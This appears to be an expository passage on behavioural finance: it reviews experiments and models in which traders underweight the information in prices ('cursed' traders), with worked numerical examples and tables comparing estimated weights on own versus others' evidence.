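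Market prices alone do not show how much weight each trader gives them. *Learning from unrealized versus realized prices* (Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, 2019) estimates that weight in a simpler setting. An asset is worth 40 or 220, with equal probability. Each trader's signal equals the probability that the asset is worth 220, given that signal alone. Trader 1 buys or sells one unit at a random price, and the price for trader 2 then moves up if trader 1 bought and down if he sold.

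Suppose trader 1 faces a price of 130. Trader 2's price is then 175 if trader 1 bought and 85 if he sold. With a signal of 0.4, trader 2 would value the asset at 112 if she ignored the price, so she would buy at 85. But a price of 85 means trader 1 had bad news, so she should value the asset at 73 and sell.

Half of the groups knew the price before they decided. The others had to submit a limit order first, stating the highest price at which they would buy. Both versions had the same available strategies and payoffs, so a rational trader would act the same way in each. Among cases where ignoring the price and using it well led to different trades, traders ignored the price in 37% of trades with limit orders, compared with 19% when they knew the price.

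The difference grew when trader 2's own signal was poor and she had more to learn from the price (44% against 22%). It persisted when a computer replaced trader 1 (45% against 18%), so the difficulty does not come from interpreting another person's behaviour. Asking traders about only one possible price, which might not come about, gave 28%. The problem therefore comes partly from having to plan for several prices and partly from reasoning about a price that does not exist yet.

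With limit orders, traders put an estimated weight of 0.60 on the information in the price and 2.54 on their own signal, although the statistical evidence that the first weight is below 1 is weak. When traders knew the price, the two weights were 1.85 and 1.36, so they overreacted to both the information in the price and their own signal.

In Grossman's and Hellwig's models, traders submit demand schedules before a price exists. The models therefore rely on the kind of inference that people in this experiment found hardest.

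### A market of traders who ignore what prices reveal

Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019), in *Financial Markets Where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, model this mistake in a linear-Gaussian market. They call traders who do not fully learn from the price "cursed". A fully cursed trader knows the price but learns nothing from it. Partially cursed traders fall between this case and the rational one.

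Take n traders with CARA preferences and no outside supply of shares. A share pays θ + ζ, where ζ is a part of the payoff about which nobody has any information. Fully cursed traders use only the prior and their own signals, so each demands

x = (E[θ | s] − p) / (ρ·(Var[θ | s] + Var(ζ)))

These demands have to add up to zero. The price therefore equals the average of the traders' estimates, and each trader's holding is proportional to the difference between her signal and the average signal:

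p = θ̄ + ξ(s̄ − θ̄)

x = ξ(s − s̄) / (ρ·(Var[θ | s] + Var(ζ)))

If Anna and Ben have their usual signals of 104 and 98, with ρ = 1 and a variance of 1 for ζ, the price is 100.80 and Anna buys 1.33 shares from Ben. Rational traders would learn the average signal from the price. The price would then be 100.89, and they would not trade. Anna's position is in effect a bet on her own signal error. It earns nothing on average and exposes her to risk.

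Each trader's volume rises with the size of the market, because a signal tends to differ more from the average of many signals than from the average of two. Eyster and colleagues contrast this with two other mistakes. Overconfident traders exaggerate the precision of their own signals, and "dismissive" traders underrate the precision of other people's. Both read the price correctly. The table shows how many shares a trader buys or sells on average in the example if she ignores the price, doubles the precision of her own signal or halves the precision of everyone else's:

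| Number of traders | Rational | Ignores the price | Doubles own precision | Halves others' precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

In a market of 100, a trader who exaggerates her own precision still knows that the price reflects 99 other signals, so her own hardly changes her estimate. The risk from ζ keeps her from betting heavily on the small remaining difference. Half weight on other people's signals, which is roughly what Angrisani and colleagues measured, therefore produces almost no trade in a large market. Ignoring the price produces a lot. (If dismissive traders also believe, wrongly, that other people's errors are correlated, volume per trader need not shrink.)

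Actual trading volume is hard to reconcile with rational models. Eyster and colleagues cite Kenneth French's calculation that American investors turned over their shares more than twice in 2007, although trading is costly and earns investors as a group nothing.

Cursed traders also make returns predictable. With many traders, if the average signal is 108, the price rises only from 100 to 106.40. The payoff averages 108, so each one-unit rise predicts a further rise of 0.25. Without noise traders, the rational price would reach 108 immediately. Dismissive traders also make the price react too little, while overconfident ones make it react too much, so that a rise predicts a later fall. When a market contains both rational and cursed traders, the rational ones buy after price rises and profit at the others' expense. Volume can then be even higher than in a market with only cursed traders.

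Publishing everyone's signals would distinguish the explanations. Cursed traders would stop trading because they would no longer need the price to learn what others know, while overconfident and dismissive traders would continue because they disagree about how precise the signals are.

How ignoring the price affects its informativeness depends on the market. In Hellwig's market, the price is equally informative whether or not traders learn from it, so ignoring it only makes their own estimates less precise. In the earlier example, those estimates have a precision of 5 instead of 9.

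In Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's experiment, traders could trade only one unit, and their failure to learn from the price did make the next price less informative. A trader with a mildly good signal of 0.6 who ignores a price of 175 values the asset at 148 and sells. A market maker who thinks the trader is rational takes the sale as bad news. The next price the researchers calculated from the actual trades explained 21% of the variance in the asset's value when traders used limit orders and 27% when they knew the price.

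### Equilibrium as a description and as a standard

On the common scale, the estimated weights look like this:

| Setting | Weight on own evidence | Weight on others' evidence | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational benchmark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predecessors' estimates (Angrisani and colleagues) | about 1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Partner's draws, seen directly (Conlon and colleagues) | 1.51 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
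| Price not yet known (Ngangoué and Weizsäcker) | 2.54 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Price known (Ngangoué and Weizsäcker) | 1.36 | 1.85 | 1.4 |

People usually give other people's information less weight than a rational agent would, but no single correction fits every setting. A model that halved the rational weight on that information would fit the students in London well and traders who already know the price badly. The format in which information arrives also changes people's weights considerably, though it would not change a rational agent's. People learned more from a price when they saw it before deciding, so showing it to them first can reduce the error.

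Equilibrium weights are not always the right standard for an individual either, because they are best only if everyone else uses them too. Anna, Ben and Clara saw 104, 98 and 107. In equilibrium, Clara gives Ben's announcement a weight of 2/3 and Anna's none. But suppose Ben gives Anna's signal half as much weight as his own and announces 100 instead of 101. Clara's equilibrium weights then yield 102.33, although the average of the three signals is 103. If she knows how Ben weighs the signals, she can reach 103 by giving Anna's announcement a weight of 1/6, Ben's 1/2 and her own signal 1/3. Weizsäcker, and Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, therefore judged participants against the best response to what others actually did.

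Giving public information too little weight is a mistake for one person but can help the group. In Vives's model, each generation sees noisy averages of earlier estimates, and people rely on this public record more than is good for later generations. If everyone gave the record half the weight that would be best for their own estimates, those estimates would contain more private information, and in the long run the record would be about 1.6 times as precise at any given date. People would underweight this better record, but the resulting loss becomes negligible as the record improves. The gain depends on later generations knowing how heavily earlier ones relied on their own signals.
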